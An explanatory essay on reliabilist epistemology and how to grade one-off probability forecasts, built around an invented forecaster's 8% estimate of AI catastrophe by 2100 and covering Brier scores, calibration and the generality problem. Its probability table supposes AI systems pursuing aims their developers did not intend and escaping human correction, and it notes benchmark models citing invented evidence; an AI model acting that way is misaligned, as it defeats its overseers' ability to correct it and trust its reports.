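# Reliabilism and the generality problem in judging a forecasting process

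## Judging a forecast by the process that produced it

Reliabilism is a family of theories in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. According to these theories, whether a belief is justified or counts as knowledge depends on how reliably the believer came to hold it. Someone who reads the time off a working clock has a justified belief about the time, but someone who guesses does not, even if the guess is right. Philosophers first developed reliabilism for ordinary beliefs, which are either true or false, and later extended it to beliefs that come in degrees, such as a forecaster's belief that an event has an 8% chance of happening.

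Reliabilism bears on forecasting because many important forecasts concern events with no close precedents, so nobody can look up how often similar cases went one way or the other. People deciding whether to trust such a forecast usually look at the reasoning behind it. Reliabilism holds that reasoning is good when its type tends to be accurate. This standard faces the generality problem. Any piece of reasoning belongs to many types, some more accurate than others, and a reliabilist has to say which type counts.

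### How little a single outcome shows

A single outcome can refute a probability forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Suppose a forecaster gives an 8% probability to an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning mass death, extinction or permanent loss of human control caused by AI. Neither outcome would refute this forecast, since it implies a 92% chance of no catastrophe, and events with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve.

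The outcome carries some information, but very little in the likelier case, where no catastrophe occurs. Suppose a second forecaster said 1%, and an onlooker initially finds the two figures equally credible. If 2100 passes without a catastrophe, that result had a probability of 0.99 under the lower forecast and 0.92 under the higher one. By Bayes' rule, the onlooker's confidence in the lower figure should rise from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.92), or about 52%. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring the higher figure by eight to one, but if it caused extinction, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

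In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026) raises this difficulty about the methods of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. To address vague expert predictions, Tetlock tied each forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and waited. Harford points out that waiting is a poor way to test a prediction that everyone will die.

### Outcome, number and reasoning

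An assessor can grade a forecast on its outcome, its number or its reasoning. Grading the outcome means checking whether the forecaster thought what happened was more likely than not. Grading the number means measuring how close the stated probability came to what happened or, over many forecasts, how well the probabilities matched the frequencies. Grading the reasoning means examining how the forecaster got from the evidence to the number. The same forecast can get different grades on each. If someone announces a 90% chance of rain because a coin landed heads, and it rains, the outcome and the number are good but the reasoning is worthless.

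People find it hard to judge the thinking behind a decision separately from its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave participants descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with how each had turned out, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking. Participants rated the thinking more highly when the result was good. Sometimes that would be sensible, because a bad result can be a sign that the decision maker overlooked something. But these participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the result was no evidence of how good the thinking was. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692, found the effect again.

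Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasoner*, built the separation into a test for AI forecasters. They gave language models questions whose answers were already known, along with a simulated date, and in the main settings let the models search only documents from before that date. They then scored the answers, the sources and, in some settings, a causal graph, which is a diagram of the events the model identified as driving the result. They added the extra scores because a model can get an answer right by having memorised it in training, or while citing invented evidence.

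Across six models, access to the dated documents raised the average share of correct answers from 58.7% to 68.8%. Models that laid out their causal reasoning in full as a graph were, if anything, slightly less accurate, at 56.6% without the documents and 64.4% with them. The reasoning score can't yet be calculated for long-range forecasts, such as those for 2100, because Chi and colleagues compared each graph with one drawn up after the event.

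An assessor can score a forecaster's written reasoning on the day of the forecast, before the outcome is known. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) describes a scheme in which a language model checks each forecaster's rationale for 60 patterns, such as the use of past occurrences and statistical reasoning, or attention to the dispositions of the key actors. The sample case is a December 2013 forecast that gave a 2% chance to a resumption of the six-party talks over North Korea's nuclear programme. An assessor who uses such a scheme needs a reason to treat a given pattern as a merit, and an obvious candidate is that forecasters who reason that way tend to be accurate.

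Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, draws a similar conclusion from the theory of probability. He argues that a probability is the output of a prediction method, which picks out some features of the situation and turns them into a number, and is never a property of the event alone. Comparing two individual predictions after the fact therefore cannot validate the methods behind them. He recommends judging a decision that rests on a single prediction by the reasons or maxims behind it, as people often do in legal and ethical reasoning.

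### Credence, Brier score and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 (certainty that an event will not happen) to 1 (certainty that it will).

The Brier score measures how far credences fall from the facts. For one forecast it is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

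(*p* − *x*)²

A forecast of 8% scores 0.08² = 0.0064 if the event does not happen and 0.92² = 0.8464 if it does. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores, and lower is better.

The score is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added up the squared gaps for every possible answer, both "rain" and "no rain", so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the figure of the formula above. Ten actual forecasts, from a period in which it rained three times, scored 0.19 on his scale, or 0.095 on the halved one. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another would have scored best by saying 30% every time, for a halved score of 0.21.

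A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the things given a 70% chance do happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) uses an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a weather forecaster is perfectly calibrated over a year if, for every probability *r* the forecaster announced, it rained on a proportion *r* of the days given that probability. The forecaster who said 30% on all ten of Brier's occasions would have been perfectly calibrated, but would have had a worse Brier score than the one who could tell wet spells from dry ones.

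Höltgen uses a looser definition, under which a set of forecasts is calibrated when the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. A single forecast of 8% cannot meet even this definition, because the sum is 0.08 and the number of events will be 0 or 1.

### Process reliabilism, types and tokens

Process reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a type of process that tends to produce true beliefs. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (1979) argued that people ordinarily count beliefs as justified when they come from processes that mostly lead to true beliefs, such as perception, memory and good reasoning, and as unjustified when they come from processes that often lead to false ones, such as wishful thinking, hunches and hasty generalisation. He left the required success rate vague because the everyday notion of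 justification is also vague, but it must be well above one half and need not reach 100%.

Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, compares a reliable process to a reliable vending machine, which usually delivers the item the customer selected even though it sometimes jams. Similarly, a justified belief can be false, and a lucky guess can be true without being justified. Reliabilism is attractive for one-off forecasts because it lets us judge the reasoning by outcomes in general rather than by the outcome of the case at hand. Its main rival is evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified when the believer's evidence supports it.

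A credence of 0.08 is neither true nor false, so the reliabilist standard, that a process tends to produce true beliefs, does not apply to it directly. Reliabilists who want to evaluate credences need another measure of success, and both the Brier score and calibration have had defenders.

The definition refers to a *type* of process, and the word "type" is important. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced the distinction between types and tokens by counting words. In *Types and Tokens*, Liebesman gives a similar example, in which a parent leaves a child a note with the word "homework" written three times. The note contains three tokens of "homework", which are the separate marks on the paper, and one type, which is the word they are all instances of.

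Processes also divide into tokens and types. A woman glances at her kitchen clock this morning and concludes that it is eight. Her glance is a process token, a particular episode that happens once. Reading a clock is a process type, a repeatable kind of episode that includes this glance and millions of others. The token produced a single belief, true or false, and has no success rate beyond that, but the type has a high one because people who read clocks are right most of the time. A reliabilist therefore grades the woman's belief by the success rate of a process type.

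Her glance is also a token of other types, however, such as reading a clock from across a room and reading that particular clock, which perhaps loses ten minutes a week. These types differ in how often they lead to the truth.

### An invented forecaster

The running example is Rao, an invented forecaster with a record of scored forecasts on nearer-term questions. Rao puts the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 8% and reached that figure as follows.

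Rao began with past disasters, such as wars, pandemics and industrial accidents, and noted how seldom any of them had killed a large share of humanity. That suggested a low figure. Rao then split the event into conditional steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| Developers build AI systems that outperform people at most strategically important work | 0.8 |
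| Some of these systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend | 0.5 |
| People fail to notice or correct this in time | 0.25 |
| The failure ends in mass death, extinction or permanent loss of control | 0.5 |

The product is 0.05, or 5%. Rao then discussed the estimate with other forecasters, several of whom pointed to routes to catastrophe that the steps omit, such as people deliberately using AI to cause mass death. Rao agreed that the product was too low and raised the estimate to 8%.

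Real forecasters have done much the same. The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together experts in fields relevant to existential risk and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 from any cause, including nuclear weapons and disease, at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%.

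An estimate of 8% would not stand out among published estimates for AI alone either, although their definitions and dates vary too much for a straight comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and the institute reports that forecasters put the probability roughly five times higher if progress is rapid. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Harford also describes a project in which AI systems make the forecasts, and they gave a less than 5% chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050.

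Nobody can check Rao's 8% against the outcomes of many similar centuries. A reliabilist would ask how accurate reasoning like Rao's is in cases where the answer is known, but two questions complicate this test. The first is whether accuracy over many cases makes a way of reasoning good or is only a sign of something else, such as proper respect for the evidence. If accuracy does make reasoning good, the second question is which cases it must hold over: all forecasts reached by multiplying conditional steps, all forecasts about new technology, all of Rao's own forecasts, or some narrower set.

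## Whether accuracy is what makes a reasoning process good

People often check a forecaster's record before trusting a new forecast, because they take a good record as evidence of good reasoning. Almost any theory of good reasoning allows this, since people who weigh evidence carefully should be right more often than people who don't. Reliabilists make the stronger claim that a tendency to be accurate is what makes reasoning good, rather than just a sign of it. They connect good reasoning with accuracy in much the same way that physics connects the temperature of a gas with the average kinetic energy of its molecules, where the temperature is that energy.

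Graham uses perception to illustrate the dispute in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*. Both sides can agree that people are entitled to believe what they see unless they have grounds for doubt, and that eyesight is mostly accurate. Reliabilists think the accuracy helps explain the entitlement, and their opponents deny this.

The dispute makes little practical difference when a forecaster has a long record on similar questions, but it matters more for Rao's 8%. If accuracy is only a sign of good reasoning, an assessor can check without a record whether the evidence supports the figure. If good reasoning consists in accuracy, the assessor has to estimate how accurate reasoning like Rao's tends to be, even if that is hard.

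### Goldman's argument

Goldman modelled his 1979 theory on ethics. A utilitarian identifies right actions by how much happiness they produce, and so explains rightness without using moral words. Goldman likewise wanted to explain justified belief without words such as "warranted", "has good grounds" or "knows", though he allowed himself "believes", "true" and "causes". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* explains this restriction by noting that someone who says a belief is justified when the believer has good reasons or solid evidence still has to say what makes reasons good or evidence solid.

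His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether a belief is justified depends on what causes the person to hold it.
2. The processes that people regard as faulty, such as wishful thinking, share a tendency to produce error.
3. The processes that people regard as sound, such as perception, share a tendency to produce truth.
4. People also regard a belief as more justified when the process behind it is more reliable.
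5. Reliability explains these judgements, and we can describe it without using words such as "reasonable".
6. So how justified a belief is depends on how reliable the process behind it is.

For the first premise, Goldman imagined a man called Nelson who believes a complex mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. His belief could not be false, but it isn't justified. For the fourth, he compared someone who glimpses a mountain goat far away with someone who gets a good look at it from 30 yards. The closer observer's belief is more justified, and beliefs formed from a close look are more often true. Conclusions from random samples are also better justified and more often right than conclusions from biased ones.

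The fifth premise is the weak point, because something other than reliability might explain the same judgements. Beddor notes that Goldman's sound processes also tend to produce beliefs that the evidence supports, and his faulty ones tend not to, so people may be responding to the evidence. A few typical examples also do not show that every reliable process justifies the beliefs it produces.

Beddor also argues in reliabilism's favor that it explains why people who want the truth should care about justification, since justified beliefs come from processes that tend to produce true beliefs. An evidentialist can reply that beliefs supported by the evidence are likely to be true, given that evidence. But if people's evidence is only what they can tell by reflection, they could follow it faithfully and be wrong most of the time.

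### Reasoning from premises

Goldman's list of sound processes includes "good reasoning", which leaves open which reasoning is good. He dealt with reasoning separately because even a flawless argument can lead to a false conclusion if its premises are false. An inference should therefore be *conditionally reliable*, meaning that a sufficient proportion of its conclusions are true when its premises are true.

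This gives the theory two parts. A belief that does not come from other beliefs, such as a belief about what one is looking at, is justified if the process that produced it is reliable. A belief inferred from other beliefs is justified if the inference is conditionally reliable and the starting beliefs are themselves justified. Beddor uses the example of a man called Ken to show why the starting beliefs matter. Ken believes that the moon is made of cheese, along with several other absurdities, and infers that all of them are true. This inference always gives a true conclusion when its premises are true, but Ken's conclusion is as absurd as his premises.

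Rao's multiplication is as sound as Ken's inference. If the four conditional probabilities are right, their product is the probability of that route to catastrophe. The quality of the forecast then depends on how Rao reached the four figures. If the 0.25 for people failing to notice or correct the problem in time was a guess, careful arithmetic does not improve it. Goldman recognised a weaker kind of merit in reasoning soundly from whatever beliefs one has, but he thought that knowledge requires the whole history of a belief to be sound.

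Another difficulty, which Goldman mentions in a note, is that a long chain of fairly reliable inferences can be very unreliable as a whole. If each of five steps goes right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five go right only 59% of the time. Goldman's rules would still count the final belief as justified. He replied that he was describing the everyday notion of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem, and that a stricter theory might avoid it. A forecaster who multiplies conditional steps would need the stricter theory.

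### Evidence and coherence as alternatives

An evidentialist would assess Rao by asking whether Rao's total evidence supports a figure near 8%. That evidence includes the history of disasters, the grounds for each step, the other forecasters' arguments, and Rao's record, which bears on how far to trust Rao's judgement.

Having the right evidence doesn't justify a belief that is based on something else. Beddor imagines a case in which every clue Hercule Poirot has points to the groundskeeper, but Poirot believes the groundskeeper is guilty only because of a ouija board. Philosophers say that Poirot has *propositional* justification, because his evidence supports the conclusion, but lacks *doxastic* justification, because his belief doesn't rest on that evidence. An evidentialist would find the same fault if Rao had collected all the evidence and then picked 8% because eight is a lucky number.

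Evidentialists and reliabilists can also disagree about a belief whose grounds the believer has forgotten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sally, who read about the health benefits of broccoli in a newspaper's science section last year and still believes in them, but no longer remembers where she learned of them. Many reliabilists say her belief is still justified, partly because she acquired it well. An evidentialist who counts only her present evidence has to justify the belief by something like her knowledge that her memory is usually right. The same question will arise if, in ten years, Rao remembers the 8% but none of the reasons for it.

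Evidentialists also have to explain what counts as having evidence. Beddor says that a memory so deeply repressed that only years of therapy could recover it should not count as evidence the person has. Evidentialists might count only the mental states that a person can access. But if "can access" means "can justifiably believe oneself to have", their account of justification is circular.

Subjective Bayesians offer a different standard. They ask that a person's credences be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, and that the person update them correctly. On learning evidence *e*, the person's new credence in a claim *p* should equal the old credence in *p* given *e*:

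new credence in *p* = old credence in (*p* and *e*) / old credence in *e*

This standard would catch some mistakes in Rao's forecast. The four steps describe only one route to catastrophe, so their figures commit Rao to an overall probability of at least 5%. Announcing 2% with the same four figures would have been incoherent. An estimate of 8% is coherent if Rao gives the other routes 3%.

The move from 5% to 8% is harder to grade. By the formula, it was correct if Rao had already thought the other forecasters' arguments were about 1.65 times as likely to come up if a catastrophe was on the way as if one was not. Rao almost certainly had no such view. Rao had overlooked some possibilities, and the updating rule is designed for learning new facts, so it is little help in repairing an omission.

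Beddor mainly objects that the standard is too permissive. He borrows an example in which someone starts out certain that space invaders are among us and that everyone needs a tin hat for protection. No evidence that is logically consistent with this belief will lower the person's credence in it, and the person breaks no Bayesian rule. Similarly, two forecasters could put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% and 90% and both meet the standard. A Bayesian can fault either forecaster only by saying which starting credences are reasonable.

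### Careful reasoning in a hostile world

The best-known objection to reliabilism is the new evil demon problem, named after the deceiving demon that Descartes imagined. It concerns cases where careful reasoning goes wrong because of the world, not the reasoner. Stewart Cohen discovered the problem and first published it in 1983, in a paper with Keith Lehrer.

In Graham's version, a woman called Norma walks around a park and forms accurate beliefs about what she sees. Vicki has exactly the same experiences, but a computer feeds them to her while she floats in a vat. Almost everything she believes about her surroundings is false, and she has no way to detect this. Many people judge that Vicki's beliefs are just as justified as Norma's. But vision is unreliable in Vicki's world, so simple reliabilism implies that her beliefs are less justified.

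Rao could have a duplicate in a world where a hidden power doctors every archive and news report. The duplicate reads the same words as Rao, reasons through the same steps and also arrives at 8%. Careful forecasts like these are usually badly wrong in that world, but the hidden power also falsifies the scores, so the duplicate sees a record as good as Rao's. A subjective Bayesian would give both forecasters the same grade, as would an evidentialist who identifies evidence with experience. A simple reliabilist would pass Rao and fail the duplicate, though neither forecaster could detect any difference.

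Some reliabilists accept this result and say that Vicki is rational, or blameless, but not justified. Beddor compares her to a driver who does 61 miles an hour in a 60 zone because the speedometer has just broken. The driver breaks the rule but has a good excuse. Beddor doubts that the comparison fully describes Vicki's position, because there seems to be nothing else she ought to believe. When she has the experience of drinking coffee, it would be odd for her to conclude that she isn't drinking any, or to keep an open mind about it.

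*Reliability and Two Kinds of Epistemic Justification* makes the related argument that Cohen's example concerns a subjective kind of justification, while reliabilists are interested in a different, objective kind. This distinction suits forecasting well. How the duplicate handled the available evidence should matter to someone deciding whether to blame Rao's duplicate, but someone deciding whether to build a policy on the duplicate's forecasts needs them to be accurate, and careful handling of doctored evidence doesn't help with that.

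Other reliabilists try to count Vicki's beliefs as justified by measuring accuracy somewhere other than her own world. Goldman suggested in 1979 that what matters is reliability in an environment that nobody has arranged to match or contradict people's beliefs. Graham objects that people rearrange their environments constantly, and that switching on a light at night doesn't stop us from being justified in believing what we see. In 1986 Goldman proposed instead that a process should be reliable in "normal worlds", meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual world. He gave this up two years later, partly because it was unclear which beliefs counted and whose they were. Another reason was an example he credited to Cohen, in which people in another world detect clairvoyance waves as we detect light. Their clairvoyant beliefs seem justified, even though clairvoyance fails in worlds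 like ours.

More recent versions define normal conditions separately for each process, as the conditions in which it can perform its function. The heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping blood is why animals have hearts. Similarly, the function of vision is to represent the surroundings accurately, and Vicki's vat prevents her vision from doing that. Beddor points out that if Vicki's ancestors had all lived in vats too, their vision would never have represented anything accurately, and it is unclear how it could have acquired that function.

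A forecasting method did not evolve, but Beddor allows that a function can also come from a designer's intentions, as a fuel gauge's does. On that view, the normal conditions for Rao's method might be those in which forecasters developed and used it, with honest archives and a fairly stable world. Rao's duplicate would then pass, but a forecaster who used the method in a period so different that it no longer worked would pass too. That is a drawback if the grade is meant to show whether to rely on a forecast for 2100.

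### Accurate hunches

Vicki's case suggests that a process can justify beliefs without being reliable, and Laurence BonJour argued in 1980 that reliability isn't enough to justify them either. BonJour's character Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance, or that he has it himself. One day he finds himself believing that the US president is in New York. Simple reliabilism implies that the belief is justified, but to BonJour it seemed irrational, because Norman has no reason to think he is clairvoyant, and if he doesn't think so, he should wonder why he holds the belief.

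Lehrer's example replaces the supernatural power with a device. A surgeon secretly implants an accurate thermometer in a man called Truetemp, along with a component that turns its readings into thoughts. Truetemp finds himself believing that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside. He never checks, and he has no idea why he believes it.

Suppose Rao, like Norman, does no reasoning, and the figure 8% simply comes into Rao's head, as figures for other questions have before. These figures are extremely accurate, but nobody has ever scored them, and Rao has no reason to trust them. A simple reliabilist would have to call this an excellent way to forecast, but most people would tell Rao to ignore the number.

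The example depends on nobody knowing how accurate the hunches are. If someone scored a few hundred of them and showed Rao the results, Rao could sensibly rely on the next one. Goldman made the same point about wishful thinking: people who discovered from experience that it worked could justifiably base their beliefs on that discovery. The objection therefore has little force against forecasters whose scores are on record, at least for the kinds of questions they have answered before. In *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, Zalabardo rejects BonJour's objections more generally, arguing that they assume a highly questionable idea of what it takes to be rational and responsible.

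Goldman later proposed an explanation for how people judge Norman and Vicki. Over time, people form mental lists of processes they consider reliable or unreliable, and they judge a new case by its closest match. Vision is on the reliable list, so Vicki passes. Clairvoyance resembles extrasensory perception, which most people list as unreliable, so Norman fails even though he is always right in the story.

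People may well judge this way, but the verdict then depends on what they *believe* to be reliable. A list can be mistaken, and two communities could have different lists. An assessor who already approves of multiplying the probabilities of conditional steps will approve of Rao's reasoning, but this does not help someone who wants to know whether the method belongs on the list.

Another reply is that Norman has evidence against his own belief. In 1986 Goldman said that Norman ought to reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed by now that his unexplained beliefs kept turning out to be true. Beddor tests this with Baby Norman, an infant clairvoyant who senses from his cot that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has not had time to notice that evidence of clairvoyance is missing, and Beddor is inclined to think that the baby's belief is justified. Rao is more like the adult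 Norman, because anyone who has forecast for a living knows that numbers that pop into people's heads are usually worth little, and so has a reason to distrust Rao's number.

Philosophers call evidence of this kind a *defeater*, because it takes away a justification the belief would otherwise have. Goldman proposed a reliabilist account of defeat in 1979. Roughly, a belief is not justified if the person could also have used another reliable process that would have led them to give it up. He was thinking of processes such as recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies, and he did not require people to gather more.

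Beddor objects that a process can be reliable and available even when there is no good reason to use it. In his example, Harry is good at predicting what advice a certain sceptical philosopher would give, and he admires the philosopher so much that he would follow it. Harry sees a tree in good light. If he consulted his imagined sceptic, he would stop believing that the tree is there, so Goldman's rule implies that his belief is unjustified. Limiting the rule to processes that Harry *should* use would avoid this result, but "should" is the kind of word that Goldman wanted to explain.

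### Combining reliability with evidence

The clairvoyance cases suggest that simple reliabilism is missing something, and evidence is the obvious candidate. Juan Comesaña proposed that a justified belief must come from a reliable process and rest on evidence that the believer has. He also used this idea to say which type of process counts. Norman's belief would not be justified because it rests on no evidence. But Beddor points out that Norman's clairvoyance might come with its own feeling, such as a ringing in the ears, and it is unclear why that feeling should not count as evidence.

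Requiring the evidence to reliably indicate the truth is not enough either, because Norman's ringing ears would meet that requirement. So would symptoms that only one disease can cause, even for a trainee doctor who has never studied the disease. It seems wrong to say that the symptoms support the diagnosis for someone who has no idea that the two are connected.

A different hybrid simply requires both that a reliable process produce the belief and that the person's total evidence support it. Beddor finds this unsatisfying because it doesn't explain evidence, support, or why total evidence should matter. The natural explanation for why it matters is that beliefs supported by all of one's evidence tend to be true. If so, the evidence requirement should follow from a more general theory about reliability, and Beddor sketches two such theories.

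One theory, called Reasons Reliabilism, defines a person's reasons in terms of reliable processes. An experience is a reason to believe something if the person has a reliable process available that tends to lead from that experience to that belief. For example, seeing the sun go down is a reason to believe that it is setting. If a conditionally reliable inference leads from that belief to the belief that night will soon fall, the person has a reason to believe that too. A defeater is a reason to think that a belief is false, or that the grounds for it do not indicate the truth. A belief is justified if the reasons for it survive all the defeaters.

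Defeaters can have defeaters of their own, and Beddor handles this with a method from the philosopher John Pollock. Every reason counts at the start, and in each later round a reason counts only if no reason that counted in the previous round defeats it. Suppose Rao's four steps support 5%, a colleague objects that they leave out deliberate misuse, and someone else shows that the colleague misread the first step, which already covers it. In the first round after the start, only the correction counts, because the objection defeats Rao's calculation and the correction defeats the objection. In the next round the calculation counts again, because the objection no longer does, and nothing changes after that. In the original story nobody answered the objection, so Rao was right to move away from 5%.

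Reasons Reliabilism also gives the expected verdict on Norman. He has never noticed any sign of being clairvoyant, and this, together with what he knows about other people's claims to clairvoyance, gives him a reason to doubt his hunch. Harry's imagined sceptic does not defeat his justification, because learning what the sceptic would advise is not a reason to think there is no tree.

Beddor's other theory concerns credences. A starting credence is justified if it comes from a reliable process, and a later one is justified if a sufficiently reliable way of updating produced it from justified credences. This fills the gap subjective Bayesians leave, because the starting credences of the believer in space invaders can now be unjustified. The theory might also explain why people should use all their evidence. R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew proved that, for any plan that departs from the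 Bayesian updating rule, some plan that follows the rule is more accurate whatever happens. But their proof measures a plan by adding the accuracy of the starting credences to that of the later ones. Beddor notes that the guarantee no longer holds if only the later ones count.

Nobody can do Bayesian updating perfectly, so he suggests asking whether a person used the most reliable method they could. By that standard, Rao did better to take account of the other forecasters' objections, even roughly, than to ignore them.

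Beddor thinks these hybrids are the most promising forms of reliabilism, though he accepts that they do not by themselves solve the new evil demon problem or the generality problem. They improve on simple reliabilism by considering everything Rao knew, but they still use reliability to determine what counts as a reason and which starting credences are acceptable. For example, the rarity of past disasters gives Rao a reason for a low estimate only if inferring that kind of estimate from that kind of history tends to produce accurate results.

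## Measuring the reliability of a process that gives probabilities

The smallest change that would let reliabilists grade credences such as Rao's 8% is to call a process reliable if most of the propositions it gives credences to are true. A proposition such as "It will rain tomorrow" is true or false even though a credence in it is not. Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, rejects this measure because it ignores the size of the credence. Suppose people know that it rains on 90% of days in their city, but they give rain a 51% chance every day for a month, and it rains every day that month. All the propositions are true, so the measure would count all the credences as justified, though they are far too low. It would also penalise a forecaster for giving 8% to things that rarely happen.

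### Average Brier score

The Brier score takes the size of the credence into account, so reliabilists could call a process reliable if its credences have a low average Brier score.

Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, explains why the score should use the squared gap between credence and outcome. Suppose a process gives 70% to a set of propositions, and 70% of them are true. The average unsquared gap is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the process had given 100% every time, the average would have been only 0.3, so this measure rewards exaggeration. Squaring the gap solves the problem. If a share *r* of the propositions is true and the process gives each of them a credence of *q*, the average Brier score is

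*r*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *r*)*q*² = (*q* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)

The term (*q* − *r*)² is zero when the credence equals the share of truths, so this credence gets the best score. Statisticians call a measure *strictly proper* if, like this one, it always gives people the best expected score for reporting the probability they believe.

The other term, *r*(1 − *r*), remains even when the credence is exactly right. A process that gives 60% to propositions of which 60% are true scores 0.24, and no other single credence would have scored better. A process that gives 90% to propositions of which 90% are true scores 0.09. Dunn objects that the first process should be able to count as just as reliable as the second.

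He illustrates this with birdwatching. One process responds to a blue patch in a tree with a credence of 0.95 that a blue jay is there, and one is there 95% of the time. Another responds to a red patch with a credence of 0.7 that a cardinal is there, and one is there 70% of the time, because berries are also red. Each credence exactly matches how often the bird is there, but their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.21. If the blue jay process gave a credence of only 0.6, which is far too low, it would score 0.17 and still beat the cardinal process. A reliabilist who used Brier scores would have to say that this poorly judged 0.6 was better justified than the well-judged 0.7.

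Tang makes a similar objection. Someone who sees the silhouette of what may be a horse should have a middling credence that it is one, and this credence could be perfectly justified. But a process that ever gives a middling credence can't have a perfect average Brier score. Tang compares this to choosing between gambles, where the most rational choice is the one with the best expected result, even if another choice would have turned out better.

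A defender of Brier scores could compare each process with the best one available. Tang replies that "available" is hard to define. If it covers every process that the laws of physics allow, there will nearly always be a better one, and middling credences will hardly ever be perfectly justified. If it covers only processes the person is able to use, the standard can be too easy to meet. Suppose someone knows that *p* implies *q* and that *q* is false, but can't work out that *p* must be false. Their credence that *p* is false may be much too low even though it comes from the best process they can use.

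The same difficulty affects Rao. A process that rightly gives 8% has an expected score of 0.0736. This is far better than the expected score of a process that rightly gives 60%, but only because the first process's questions are easier to score well on.

### Calibration and nearby worlds

Dunn concludes that reliability is calibration. He groups a process's propositions by the credence it gave them and, for each group, squares the difference between that credence and the share of propositions that are true. The score is the average of these squared differences, weighted by group size. For a process that always gives the same credence, the score is the (*q* − *r*)² in the formula above. The original blue jay and cardinal processes both get a perfect score of zero, and the overcautious blue jay process gets (0.6 − 0.95)² = 0.1225.

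Goldman had considered a standard of this kind in 1986 and rejected it. He imagined an agent who has opinions about many propositions, 70% of which are true. If she gives every one of them a credence of 0.7, she is perfectly calibrated, but Goldman thought it clearly wrong to call her perfectly reliable.

Dunn replies that reliability depends on more than actual results, even for ordinary beliefs. He describes a professor who each day lies to the first student who asks a question, tells the truth to the second, and keeps alternating. By luck, Jane has always been an even-numbered visitor, so everything she has learned from him is true, but asking him is still an unreliable way to find things out. To assess her process, we should also count the beliefs she would have formed in nearby possible worlds, where things went in ways they easily could have. Across these worlds, we vary accidents,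 such as her place in the queue, but keep her process and any non-accidental patterns, such as the professor's alternating, the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the propensity sense of reliability, as opposed to the frequency sense, which covers only the actual world.

If Goldman's agent matched the 70% by chance, she would not match it in nearby worlds where she had opinions about other things, so she is not reliable. Dunn admits that the line between accidents and real patterns is vague. He also accepts that one version of the trick still works. If someone who has a credence in a proposition always has one in its negation too, exactly half of these propositions are true in every possible world, so giving 0.5 to all of them guarantees perfect calibration. Dunn compares this to seeing a tiger running towards you and believing only that there either is or isn't a tiger,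 which would be a useless way to form beliefs even though it would never lead to a false one.

Considering possible cases also helps us assess processes that people use only once. Tang imagines a weather forecaster who makes one prediction and dies, but who would otherwise have continued exactly like a colleague who was calibrated over many years. The one prediction seems as justified as the colleague's first. We can infer from the colleague's record how the forecaster would have done, but we have no such record for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

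### What calibration misses

Suppose three forecasters answer the same 100 questions, and 50 of the events happen. Ana says 50% every time. Ben says 90% for 50 of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% for the other 50, of which 5 happen. Cleo says 70% wherever Ben says 90%, and 30% wherever he says 10%.

| Forecaster | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
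| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Cleo | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Lower scores are better in every column. The Brier score is the sum of the other two, a result Dunn credits to work by Sanders and Murphy in the 1960s and 1970s. The refinement score is the average of *r*(1 − *r*) over the groups. It is low when a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't, an ability called discrimination.

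Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ana's forecasts don't help anyone decide which events to prepare for. Cleo's forecasts are the worst calibrated of the three, but they are much more useful than Ana's, and someone who knew her habits could correct them.

Dunn accepts this kind of result. In his example, 100 patients have swollen fingers and 70 of the fingers are broken. One process gives each patient a 70% chance of a break. A second process also considers pain. It gives a 90% chance to the 50 patients in severe pain, 45 of whom have a break, and a 50% chance to the other 50, 25 of whom have a break. If these proportions are not accidental, both processes are perfectly calibrated, but any doctor would prefer the second. Dunn says that the two are equally reliable and that the second has a further merit, which the refinement score may measure. He suggests that a doctor who could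 use either would be more justified in using the second, because it uses more evidence. If so, justification must depend on more than calibration.

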